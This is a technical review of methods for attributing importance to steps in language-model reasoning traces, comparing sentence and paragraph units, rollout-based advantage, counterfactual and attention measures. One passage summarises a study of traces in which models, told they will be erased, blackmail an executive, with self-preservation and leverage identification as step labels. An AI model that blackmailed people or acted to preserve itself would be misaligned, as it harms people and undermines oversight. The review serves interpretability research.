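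Average scores were lower for tasks with longer traces. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the average size of a score was 0.226 on grade-school problems, 0.090 on MATH problems and 0.051 on graduate-level science questions. A step mostly influences the few steps after it, so in a trace with many steps, most pairs of steps are far apart and score close to zero. The lower average therefore doesn't show that individual steps matter less in science. Dividing the same trace into smaller steps would probably lower the average too.

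A step's position can distort an average in the same way. When Wei and colleagues averaged each step's influence over all later steps, many of their curves rose steeply near the end of the trace. They attribute the rise to the calculation, because an early step's average includes many distant steps, while a late step's includes only a few nearby ones. They corrected for this by giving nearby steps more weight.

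Dividing a step's score by its length gives its average effect per word instead of its total effect. In the example, sentence 2 has eight words and adds 0.60, or 0.075 per word. Merging sentences 2 to 4 gives a step of 23 words that adds 0.77, so the total effect is larger but the effect per word falls to about 0.033.

### Noise and the number of comparisons

Researchers estimate an advantage by subtracting one sampled value from another, and both contain error. With N rollouts at each boundary, the standard error of the difference is

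√(Vᵢ₋₁(1 − Vᵢ₋₁)/N + Vᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)/N)

With 50 rollouts, the standard error is 0.10 when both values are near 0.50 and about 0.03 when both are near 0.97. In the example, it would be about 0.08 for both sentence 2 and sentence 3. Sentence 2's advantage of +0.60 is therefore clearly real, but sentence 3's advantage of +0.02 could easily be measured as −0.06 or +0.10.

Cutting a trace more finely tends to reduce the true change in each step, but not the error in estimating that change. Errors can also make neighbouring steps seem to have opposite effects. If the estimate after sentence 1 is 0.10 too low, sentence 1 will look 0.10 more harmful than it is, and sentence 2 will look 0.10 more helpful. If both sentences are in one step, this error cancels because the step's measured importance doesn't depend on the value between them.

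More steps also mean more chances for noise to look like an effect. If a trace's value never changed, testing every step at the usual 5% significance level would produce about seven false alarms with 144 sentences and about 30 with 600 steps. A stricter test produces fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. Du and colleagues calculate that a single comparison with 50 rollouts can reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more when the value is near 0.50. Detecting a change of 0.10 would take about 392 rollouts at each boundary.

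They solve this by pooling neighbouring boundaries. A program finds stretches of the trace where the value stays level and combines the rollouts in each, so a stretch of 25 steps supplies 1,250 rollouts. It calls the step between two stretches consequential if the value probably changed by more than 0.1 and only that step could plausibly be responsible. In simulated traces with a single jump of 0.2, it identified the correct step about three quarters of the time, compared with about 40% for separate tests. In traces whose value never changed, it flagged fewer than 0.04%, while separate tests flagged 14% to 25%.

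The method still depends on the size of the steps, because it assumes that values change in jumps. When Du and colleagues simulated a steady rise over five steps, the program attributed the change to a single step in 81% of traces. Dividing a paragraph into sentences can turn one jump into a steady rise like this. The program also requires at least two neighbouring boundaries at each level, so it misses a dip that lasts for only one boundary. In the base-16 example, it could flag the repair in sentence 2 but not the mistake in sentence 1.

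### When is a replacement different?

Counterfactual importance requires a rule for deciding whether a sampled sentence differs in meaning from the original. Bogdan and colleagues use a small model that turns each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers. They compare the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If the similarity is below 0.8, they count the sampled sentence as different. They chose 0.8 because it was the median in their data, so about half of all sampled sentences counted as different.

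An invented example shows how the threshold affects a score. Suppose 20 of 100 rollouts from the end of sentence 1 begin with another proposal to convert to decimal, and 16 of these reach 19. The other 80 begin differently, and four of them reach 19. The overall value is still 0.20.

| Rollouts that count as different | Their value | Importance of sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 (resampling importance) | 0.20 | 0.83 |
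| The 80 that don't propose conversion | 0.05 | 1.34 |
| Those 80, plus 10 proposals in unusual wording | 0.13 | 1.03 |

The last row assumes that eight of the ten reworded proposals lead to 19. With a higher threshold, more paraphrases count as different, and the score moves back towards resampling importance. If the threshold is too low, few rollouts remain, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten of the 100 replacements differ.

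A similarity threshold that suits sentences may not suit larger steps. Two paragraphs about the same calculation can have similar wording but differ in one decisive sentence, and a single similarity score may not reflect that difference. The comparison model also processes at most 256 tokens, so any text in a step beyond that limit would not affect the score. A researcher who switched from sentences to paragraphs would need to choose a new threshold, and that choice could cause part of any change in the results.

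### Do longer steps score higher?

Khandoga and colleagues directly measured how a span's length relates to its importance, using 13,737 spans from 1,467 solutions to grade-school problems. A span was typically a calculation or a sentence. They replaced each span with a placeholder of equal length to keep the other tokens in the same positions. Replacing longer spans caused larger drops in the log probability of the answer. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.56, so length accounts for about 31% of the variation in a linear fit.

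Part of this effect is expected, since a longer span usually contains more information. But a longer span also leaves a longer run of placeholders, and Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that models have not seen such text in training. The answer may become less likely partly because the input is unfamiliar to the model. Length also leaves much of a step's measured importance unexplained, and they note that a wordy restatement can be long and still unimportant.

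One remedy is to compare steps of similar length. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this when they tested their own importance score. They divide a trace into windows and calculate ℓₖ, the average log probability per token of the correct answer if the model had to give it right after window k. The score is

gₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − the highest earlier ℓ)

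A window gets credit only if it makes the correct answer more likely than at any earlier point. If the immediate answers in the base-16 example had the same probabilities as the rollouts, sentence 2 would score ln(0.80/0.50) = 0.47, with no credit for the rise from 0.20 back to 0.50. The first paragraph would also score 0.47, so this measure avoids the cancellation, but only by ignoring the drop in probability that sentence 1 caused.

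Li and colleagues deleted late windows from 570 correct traces and let the model continue. Deleting high-scoring windows lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for random windows and 1.3 for low-scoring ones. They matched the windows by position and token length, so length alone can't explain the high scores.

They also report that only 4% of windows raised the probability of the correct answer by more than 0.5, and that longer traces had a smaller share of high-gain windows. They take this as evidence that longer traces contain more redundant reasoning. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A trace can therefore contain at most one gain of more than 0.5 unless the probability falls along the way, so cutting the trace into more windows lowers the share by itself.

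### Experiments with different step sizes

Researchers who have sampled rollouts at every sentence can test how step size affects advantage or resampling importance without sampling more. Larger steps made of whole sentences start and end at boundaries already sampled, so researchers can recalculate the scores for paragraphs, marker-word steps or random groups of sentences. Published experiments have mostly tested step size less directly.

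Li and colleagues used their importance score to train models to reason more briefly, penalising windows that added little. They normally used windows of about 350 tokens, extended to the next line break. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they also tried other ways of dividing the trace:

| Division used in training | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
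| Original model | 83.4% | 4,777 | 23.3% | 12,247 |
| Sentences | 79.3% | 1,319 | 21.3% | 4,128 |
| Newlines | 84.4% | 1,450 | 22.5% | 4,307 |
| Marker words | 85.7% | 1,788 | 23.3% | 5,306 |
| 350-token windows | 86.5% | 1,597 | 23.3% | 4,627 |

With windows of 150 tokens, MATH accuracy fell to 83.6%. On the 2024 AIME problems, accuracy was 34.0% with 350-token windows and 29.0% with 650-token windows, and responses were over 50% longer with the larger windows. Li and colleagues conclude that very short windows fragment the estimates of importance, while very long ones are too coarse to show where to shorten the trace.

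The results fit that explanation, but they cover only accuracy and length after training, not which steps ranked highest under each division. The AIME difference also averages one and a half problems out of 30. Li and colleagues allowed at most 25 windows per trace and enlarged the windows if there would be more. If that limit also applied to the 150-token setting, any response over 3,750 tokens had windows longer than 150 tokens.

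Gwak and colleagues tested how step boundaries affect scores based on uncertainty rather than importance. They averaged the model's entropy over the tokens in each step and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1 within each trace. A trace's local score counts sudden changes between neighbouring steps, defined as those more than three standard deviations from the average change. Its global score is the variance across all steps. When steps were split at blank lines, traces with few sudden changes and high variance tended to be correct more often.

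To check this result, they repeated the comparison with windows of 2,048 tokens and with marker words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively". Each time, they scored five traces per problem and compared the accuracy of choosing the highest-scoring trace with that of choosing the lowest-scoring one. The table shows the result counts for three models on three competitions of 30 problems each.

| Division | Few sudden changes better | Tied | Worse | High variance better | Tied | Worse |
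|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2,048-token windows | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marker words | 7 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Gwak and colleagues call the trends stable, but the nine ties are poor evidence for that. They count a tie as agreement because they require only that traces with few sudden changes do no worse than the others. The ties probably arose because the windows were too large for the local score to work. In Li and colleagues' tests, one of the same models averaged 11,076 tokens on the 2025 AIME problems. A trace of that length has six windows and therefore five changes between windows. None of five numbers can lie more than two standard deviations from their average, so none of these changes can reach the threshold of more than three that counts as sudden. A trace would need at least 12 windows, or more than 22,528 tokens, for even one change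 to count. If all five traces for a problem score zero, choosing the highest or the lowest score can select the same trace.

Splitting traces at marker words preserved most of the local result but weakened the global one. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME problems, with steps split at blank lines, choosing the trace with the highest variance gave 52% accuracy, and choosing the lowest gave 33%. With marker words, the highest-variance trace gave 27% and the lowest gave 43%. The marker-word figures come from one run and the blank-line figures from an average of three, so chance may explain some of the reversals, although the marker-word gap here is five problems out of 30.

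## Which kinds of step come out as most important, and why do studies differ?

Bogdan et al. and Du et al. both ranked function labels by importance on mathematics problems. They used nearly the same labels, but their rankings only partly agree. Both place uncertainty management near the top. Bogdan et al. also rank plan generation highly, whereas Du et al., who studied a small model in its thinking mode, rank active computation highly. The disagreement could have several explanations, because the studies divided traces differently, measured importance differently, and used different models and problems.

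### Three measures on the same traces

Bogdan and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems and chose ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each, cut all 20 into sentences, and drew 100 rollouts at every sentence. They left out the end of each trace, where more than 98% of rollouts already gave the same answer. Because of how the problems were chosen, the results describe problems near the limit of the model's ability, and hardly any sentence could change the answer on a problem that it always solves.

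When they stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, active computation sentences changed the answers most. In the base-16 example, a model forced to answer just after deciding to convert to decimal will probably still answer 20, because 19 doesn't appear until sentence 4. Measuring importance with forced answers therefore favors the calculation over the decision to convert, which ranks higher in full rollouts.

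Counterfactual importance, which compares full rollouts with and without a sentence's meaning, gave a different ranking. Plan generation and uncertainty management sentences scored higher than fact retrieval and active computation. Among the rarer labels, problem setup scored fairly high, self checking low and final answer emission lowest. Bogdan and colleagues call sentences with outsized influence "thought anchors" and say they are typically planning or backtracking sentences.

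These are averages per sentence, so active computation, which is about twice as common as plan generation, could still have more influence in total.

The average for active computation also rests on less evidence. When the model rewrote a planning or uncertainty sentence, the new sentence often had a different meaning. Rewritten calculations differed less often, which left fewer rollouts for estimating their importance. This shortage probably doesn't explain the low score for computation, because random differences between two small samples tend to raise a KL divergence, which should have made calculations look more important.

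Bogdan and colleagues repeated the experiment with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems and found a similar ranking. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one model, but both models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces and may share its reasoning patterns.

### Which sentences the model attends to

The third measure uses attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it processes a new one. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 attention heads, each of which distributes attention over earlier text differently. Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads whose attention is concentrated on a few sentences, and called them receiver heads. They scored each sentence by how much attention it received from the 16 most concentrated heads, ignoring attention from the sentences just after it.

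Plan generation, uncertainty management and self-checking sentences received the most attention, and active computation received little. Self-checking ranks near the top by attention but low by counterfactual importance. This may be because a check affects the text that follows, which carries it out and reports the result, but the check often confirms the answer the model already had.

The heads were chosen because they concentrate their attention, but the sentences they concentrate on may not be important. To test whether the heads matter, Bogdan and colleagues switched off groups of them while the model solved 32 problems. Accuracy was 64.1% with all heads working. It fell to 27.7% without the 512 most concentrated heads and to 37.3% without 512 others from the same layers. With 256 heads switched off, accuracy was 48.8% without the most concentrated heads and 52.7% without the others,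 and the margins of error overlapped widely. Switching off 128 made no clear difference. The experiment therefore only indirectly supports a score based on 16 heads.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of score and the same labels to traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and also found that many high-scoring sentences involved planning or self-reflection.

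### Weak agreement between measures

Bogdan and colleagues also calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put sentences in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Besides resampling and attention scores, they measured how blocking attention to one sentence affected later ones.

| Measures compared | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads, and effect on later sentences by resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
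| Blocked attention, and resampling, for pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Attention from receiver heads, and effect on later sentences by blocked attention | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

The correlations were positive in almost every trace (18 of 20 for the first row and 19 of 20 for the second), so the measures are related. But with a correlation of 0.2, a sentence's rank on one measure is a weak predictor of its rank on another. The correlations are weak partly because of sampling noise in the rollouts and partly because of the distance between sentences. The second correlation rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

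All three correlations concern effects on later sentences, so they don't show whether the sentences that change the final answer also receive the most attention.

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Wei and colleagues point out that the blocked-attention measure compares all the tokens the model might have written in a later sentence, rather than measuring how much less likely the actual sentence became. Resampling also includes indirect effects, in which one sentence leads to a second that leads to a third.

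Bogdan and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and list several limits. A later sentence may have several sufficient causes, so removing one of them changes nothing. They did not formally study how models correct their own errors. Blocking attention creates conditions that did not occur in the model's training. Position also affects a sentence's attention score. A late sentence competes for attention with a larger number of earlier ones, which lowers its score, but it is closer to the sentences that follow, which raises it. They looked for signs that position had distorted their findings and found none.

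### Paragraph steps in smaller models

Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and generated ten responses to each with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models can reason at length (thinking mode) or answer more directly, and most of the experiment used the direct mode. The thinking-mode results come from the smallest model on three of the benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GSM8K) and cover 731 responses, after the longest were excluded.

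They drew 50 rollouts at each blank line, and GPT-5.4-mini labelled the steps with the eight functions and a ninth label for formatting. For each label, they then calculated the share of steps that were consequential, meaning that the value for the response's own answer very probably changed by more than 0.1.

In incorrect responses, steps that state the final answer were most often consequential, whether thinking mode was on or off. In correct responses, the most often consequential steps were active computation and uncertainty management with thinking on, and uncertainty management and self-checking with thinking off.

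The thinking-mode ranking is an average over three benchmarks with different rankings. In correct responses, uncertainty management ranked first on both sets of AIME problems, while active computation ranked first on GSM8K, whose word problems need mostly arithmetic. Final answer emission ranked second on AIME 2025 but was among the least consequential labels on the other two benchmarks.

Small counts may explain some of these differences. Du and colleagues found 617 consequential steps in the thinking-mode responses. Across nine labels, two outcomes and three benchmarks, that averages about 11 steps per combination, and a count of 11 has a standard error of about 3. The data are therefore better evidence for uncertainty management's high rank than for the order of the labels around it.

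Du and colleagues suggest that the non-thinking model often invents a wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it. But their program drops measurements from the final-answer step onwards, so some of the steps with this label may be earlier statements of an answer. The thinking model more often reached its wrong answers gradually. In 59% of its incorrect responses, the probability of the wrong answer rose over many steps, and in 24% a single step accounted for at least half of the rise. Counting large jumps therefore leaves out much of what happened in the gradual cases.

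### Steps after the first correct answer

*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* has no function labels, but it does compare steps before and after the trace first reaches the correct answer. The researchers split traces at marker words that follow a blank line and used integrated gradients to give each token a score, positive if it supported the correct answer and negative if it worked against it. For a segment of N tokens with scores gₙ, they calculated

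strength = Σ|gₙ|/√N

consistency = |Σgₙ|/Σ|gₙ|

A segment of three tokens with scores of 3, −1 and 2 has a strength of 6/√3, or about 3.5, and a consistency of 4/6, or about 0.67. A segment counts as important if it is one of the strongest in its trace and its consistency is not too high. The second condition is based on the idea that a passage whose token scores all have the same sign is often a superficial explanation, while a mixture of signs suggests that the model is weighing possibilities.

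In correct traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 40% of important segments came after the first segment that reached the correct answer. The paper concludes that later verification and exploration can be crucial. But 57% of unimportant segments came before the first correct answer, which leaves at most 43% after it. Important and unimportant segments were therefore split almost the same way between the two parts of the trace, so the 40% figure is weak evidence that later segments are especially important.

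Steps after the first correct answer could also score as important by rollouts. In the real base-16 trace, the model first reaches 19 bits in sentence 41, but its rollouts don't all end in that answer until after sentence 73. From then on, steps score close to zero by rollouts. They can still score high by integrated gradients, which measure how the existing text supports the answer, whether or not the answer was still in doubt.

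The paper argues that forcing answers and removing single segments both underestimate indirect contributions, such as an early attempt that rules out a wrong approach. Integrated gradients have a similar limit. They are calculated on a finished trace, so they don't measure how a plan made the model more likely to write the calculations that followed.

The list of marker words also matters. Another list, which included "Hmm" and plain "But" instead of only phrases such as "But wait", raised the average number of segments per trace from 22.5 to 33.5. With this list, a model trained on the important segments scored 51.5%, up from 46.9%, when it always chose the most likely token. When it sampled its answers, the score barely changed (51.5%, compared with 51.7%). The paper doesn't compare which passages counted as important under the two lists.

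### A change of measure outside mathematics

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a fictional scenario in which a model managing a company's email learns that an executive is about to erase it and is having an affair. They collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models and drew 100 rollouts per sentence. Their six labels suit the scenario and include plan generation, leverage identification (noticing information that could put pressure on someone) and self-preservation.

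All the labels scored about the same on counterfactual importance. Macar and colleagues suspected this was because models often restate a removed idea later. They introduced a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, which uses only rollouts where no sentence similar to the removed one appears later. Plan generation stood out on this measure, while self-preservation had almost no effect (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). The traces, sentences and labels were the same both times, so the change in measure produced the new ranking.

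The high score for plan generation may partly follow from the definition. A trace that ends in blackmail will nearly always contain a plan to blackmail someone, so keeping only the rollouts without such a plan removes most of those that end in blackmail, whatever effect the original sentence had. The low score for self-preservation is harder to explain this way, especially since the labelling prompt put plans that stressed self-preservation in that category.

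### The studies side by side

| Study | Unit | Labels | Measure | Model | Data | Highest-ranked steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | sentence | eight functions | forced-answer importance | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 20 traces, 10 MATH problems | active computation |
| Bogdan and colleagues | sentence | eight functions | counterfactual importance | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 20 traces, 10 MATH problems | plan generation, uncertainty management |
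| Bogdan and colleagues | sentence | eight functions | attention from receiver heads | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 20 traces, 10 MATH problems | plan generation, uncertainty management, self checking |
| Du and colleagues | text between blank lines | eight functions and formatting | share of steps with an advantage larger than 0.1 in size | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on | 731 responses, three benchmarks | correct: active computation, uncertainty management; incorrect: final answer emission |
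| Du and colleagues | text between blank lines | eight functions and formatting | share of steps with an advantage larger than 0.1 in size | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking off | 1,800 responses, six benchmarks | correct: uncertainty management, self checking; incorrect: final answer emission |
| *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* | segment opened by a marker word | none | integrated gradients | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | correct traces on a set of 817 mathematics problems | 40% of important segments follow the first correct answer |
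| Macar and colleagues | sentence | six roles | counterfactual importance | four open-weight models | 20 blackmail traces per model | no clear leader |
| Macar and colleagues | sentence | six roles | counterfactual++ importance | four open-weight models | 20 blackmail traces per model | plan generation |

### What could explain the disagreement?

The measure alone can change a ranking, as the first three rows show. But one difference between counterfactual importance and advantage probably works in the wrong direction to explain why Du and colleagues rank active computation above planning. Counterfactual importance leaves out rollouts that repeat the original step, while advantage includes them. Du and colleagues prove that leaving out exact repeats changes an advantage A to

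A/(1 − π)

where π is the probability that the model writes the same step again. In the base-16 example, sentence 2 had an advantage of 0.60, and 20 of 100 rollouts repeated its proposal. If those count as exact repeats, its score rises to 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. A predictable calculation that the model would repeat 90% of the time would have its advantage multiplied by ten. Leaving out repeats should therefore favour calculations, yet planning did better in the study that left them out. The formula applies to differences in value and not to KL divergences, so it is only a guide.

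How researchers summarise the scores could matter more. Bogdan and colleagues averaged them, whereas Du and colleagues counted the steps that scored above a threshold. The next table gives an invented example with 20 steps of each kind.

| | Planning | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in value | one of 0.80, the rest zero | three of 0.15, the rest zero |
| Average change | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Share of steps above 0.1 | 5% | 15% |

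Planning steps rank highest by average importance, but computation ranks highest by the share of steps that are important. Both studies could be right about the same traces if planning steps are usually unimportant but occasionally decisive.

Treating each paragraph as a step could also make computation look more important, because a plan's importance can be attributed to calculations in the same step. But this can only happen in paragraphs with more than one sentence, and the paragraphs that Chen and colleagues studied averaged only about 1.6 sentences, so many steps would be unaffected.

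The labels look similar, but different models assigned them. The prompt for GPT-4o put "proposing alternative plans" under uncertainty management, while Du and colleagues' definition of that label mentions doubt, reconsidered assumptions and backtracking. A proposal to try another method could therefore count as uncertainty management in one study and planning in another, even if its effect were the same.

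The models and problems differ as well. A model with 1.7 billion parameters probably makes more arithmetic mistakes than one with 14 billion, so the result of a calculation is less certain in advance and can change the outcome more. However, Du and colleagues found that rankings were largely stable from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on the harder benchmarks, although they tested this only with thinking off. They also sampled at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6, which makes rollouts more varied because unlikely tokens are chosen more often. Bogdan and colleagues chose only problems that were moderately difficult for their model, whereas Du and colleagues included many easy ones. In thinking mode, 61% of Du and colleagues' responses were more likely than not to reach the correct answer at every step.

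Bogdan and colleagues also combined correct and incorrect traces, while Du and colleagues separated them. This difference can affect the rankings, since final answer emission ranks first only in incorrect responses. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

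Some of these comparisons change only one thing. Bogdan and colleagues changed the measure, and later the model, while keeping the problems, unit and labels. Du and colleagues compared benchmarks and model sizes. But neither study split the same traces into steps in two ways or had two judges label the same steps. The unit, measure, summary, judge, model, problems and temperature all differed between the studies, so we can't tell from the published rankings how much each contributed to the disagreement.

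### A controlled test

A better experiment would use one set of traces and draw rollouts at every sentence boundary, treating every blank line as a boundary too. Every paragraph boundary would then also be a sentence boundary, so the same rollouts would give the advantage of every paragraph. The rollouts from Du and colleagues begin at blank lines, so they can be reused for larger steps but not for the sentences inside a paragraph.

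The table shows what else researchers could change while keeping the traces the same.

| Change | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Sentences to paragraphs, using advantage | label the paragraphs |
| Advantage to resampling importance | none, if the rollouts' answers were saved |
| Average score to share above 0.1 | none |
| One judge to another | label the same steps again |
| Full rollouts to forced answers | sample short answers at each boundary |
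| Sentence to paragraph counterfactual importance | find replacement paragraphs with a different meaning |

The last change is the hardest because the researchers can't simply reuse the sentence-level replacements. A replacement may differ from a paragraph's first sentence but still begin a paragraph with the same meaning as the original. If the researchers saved the full text of each rollout, they could compare its first paragraph with the original paragraph, using a new similarity threshold. Where too few paragraphs differed, they would have to sample more rollouts.

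The same judge should label the sentences and the paragraphs, using the same definitions, and people should check a sample of both. The researchers should also randomly group neighbouring sentences into steps as long as the paragraphs. If active computation rises in the ranking with both the real paragraphs and the random groups, longer steps are the likely cause. If it rises only with the real paragraphs, the position of the blank lines also matters.

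Plain advantages are better for the first comparison than the consequential steps of Du and colleagues, because their program pools neighbouring boundaries and its ability to detect changes varies with the number of steps. Margins of error should come from resampling whole problems, since steps from the same trace are not independent. Those margins could be wide with ten problems, the number Bogdan and colleagues used. Their 20 traces already required about 288,000 rollouts, so a larger test would probably need a smaller model or shorter traces.

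Running the test on both R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-1.7B, with the same problems and temperature and with both sentences and paragraphs as steps, would separate the effect of the unit from that of the model. If computation ranks above planning in both models only when the steps are paragraphs, the choice of unit is enough to produce the disagreement. If computation ranks above planning only in Qwen3-1.7B, and does so with either unit, the difference between the models is the better explanation.

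## Does a step's wording reveal its effect on the answer?

In one trace that Du and colleagues examined, a model working on a competition geometry problem wrote twice, in similar words, that it might have made an error. At step 220 it wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and at step 305 "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". Step 220 did not change the probability that the model would reach its final answer, which was correct. Step 305 raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%, because it led the model to find a sign error in the position of one point.

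Both steps appear to have the same role, since each reads as a self-check or an expression of doubt, but writing them had very different effects. A function label records only the apparent role. The wording of step 305 is more specific, but models often raise specific doubts that turn out to be groundless. A reader would have to check the coordinates of point A to learn that this doubt was justified.

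### Finding the steps that mattered

Du and colleagues tested whether language models could find the consequential steps in a response by reading it. Most of the test used responses from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, in which only about 2% of steps were consequential. The judges were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge received the question, the correct answer, the whole response and one step, and estimated the step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1.

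They also trained the same four models as critics. Each critic learned from the rollout results to predict the value after each step, and the difference between neighbouring predictions gave the advantage. The training data came from five sets of mathematics problems. They tested the critics on held-out responses from those sets and on responses to a sixth set, AMC 23.

Consequential steps are too rare for accuracy to be a useful score, so the researchers ranked the steps by predicted importance and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve shows how precision, the share of flagged steps that are consequential, changes as the judge flags more of the ranked list and recall rises.

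Suppose two of ten steps are consequential and a judge ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first rank and 2/4 at the fourth. Averaging these figures, a common way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve, gives 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking of a long list scores about the share of its steps that are consequential, here 0.02.

Even a perfect judge could not score 1 in this experiment, because the rollouts used to label steps as consequential contain sampling error. To estimate a realistic maximum, called the noise ceiling, Du and colleagues split the 50 rollouts at each boundary in half, ranked the steps using one half, and tested the ranking against labels from the other. This gave an area of about 0.6. The estimate is conservative, because a judge who knew the true values would do better than a ranking based on 25 rollouts per boundary.

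The best judge scored 0.065 on the held-out responses, about three times the score of a random ranking but only a ninth of the ceiling. The smallest judge did no better than chance. When the researchers took the difference between a judge's estimates of the value before and after each step, even the largest judge did no better than chance, probably because errors in the two estimates were larger than most real changes.

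Training helped much more with incorrect responses than with correct ones. On incorrect responses, the critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on held-out data and 0.18 to 0.32 on AMC 23, roughly half the ceiling. On correct responses, they scored 0.065 to 0.10, or 10% to 20% of the ceiling. The next table shows how many of the steps that the stronger critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential.

| Responses | Test data | Precision of critics | Noise ceiling |
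|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | held-out | 55–60% | about 61% |
| Incorrect | AMC 23 | 55–72% | about 62% |
| Correct | held-out | 8–16% | 72% |
| Correct | AMC 23 | 18–29% | 56% |

### Why incorrect responses may be easier

Du and colleagues caution that this gap may be partly spurious. In incorrect responses, the steps that state a final answer are often consequential, and a critic can recognise such a step without understanding what went wrong. They also suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to see than the idea that made a solution work.

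Another of their results supports the caution. The figures above use the probability of the answer that the response gave. With the probability of the correct answer instead, the critics did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones, relative to chance. This change affects only incorrect responses, because the two probabilities are the same for a correct one. A step that states a wrong answer can make that answer much more likely while barely changing the probability of the correct one, which may already be close to zero. The critics may therefore have been better at finding steps where a model settled on a wrong answer than steps that made the correct answer less likely. Removing the steps that state an answer and scoring the critics again would test this.

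The critics' size made little difference in the main test, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that the text may contain little usable information about importance. But the five training sets contained only 150 problems, so the larger critics may have had too few examples to learn from. The judges improved with size, and none had more than 32 billion parameters, so a frontier model might do considerably better.

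The pattern was similar for Qwen3-8B and for Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode. In thinking mode, about 0.5% of steps were consequential, and the critics scored 0.037 to 0.066 against a ceiling of about 0.3.

### Checks and arguments without an effect

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the checks they write. They changed numbers earlier in a trace, kept a correct self-check that followed, and made the model answer immediately. In one example the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, but in another it ignored an equally correct check and answered wrongly.

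They turned this idea into a score for every step. The analyst makes small changes to the numbers in the step and measures how much the probability of the model's original answer falls, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers altered too, then averages the sizes of the two differences. Suppose that altering sentence 4 of the base-16 example lowers the probability of 19 from 0.97 to 0.87 when sentences 1 to 3 are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.10 when they are altered. The score is then (0.10 + 0.40)/2 = 0.25.

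On MATH problems, over 30% of steps from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. These low-scoring steps included self-checks, but most were intermediate calculations. The experiments covered models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters, so steps with little effect are not limited to small models. Like other measures based on forced answers, the method probably underestimates the effect of plans. Plans also often contain no numbers to alter.

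A whole response can also look like deliberation when the prompt has already settled the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, 100 posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. An online community had judged that all of them had. The model disagreed with the community on 37% of the posts, and on 95% when the prompt also mentioned an expert who thought the writer was not in the wrong. With the expert's opinion included, the responses still weighed intentions and consequences and were nearly as long, averaging 16 sentences instead of 19. But only 15% of them contained a consequential step, compared with 58% without the expert's opinion.

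### Can people tell which steps had an effect?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave a similar task to 80 people with university degrees. Each person answered 50 questions about traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on grade-school problems. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences. Deleting one of the four changed what the model wrote in place of the target, and participants had to pick that one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

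The definition of influence explains part of this result. In one problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One candidate restates the problem, including the 60 metres. The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model continued with "So first, maybe I should find". A participant who chose the restatement would have correctly identified an earlier source of the 60 metres but would have been marked wrong. The models solved all of these problems, so many of the changes probably affected only the order in which a model mentioned simple facts. The test therefore shows that people are poor at predicting what a model will write next after a deletion, but not that they fail to see what the answer depends on.

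### Predicting importance from activations

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, compared reading the text with reading the model's activations. They defined importance by whether a model could do without a step, and worked with five open-weight models on two sets of mathematics problems. For each trace, they:

1. Kept only problems that the model solved with its reasoning but got wrong at least four times in five without it.
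2. Removed steps that stated the answer or were enough to produce it alone.
3. Cut the trace at the earliest point where the model, made to answer at once, was right at least four times in five.
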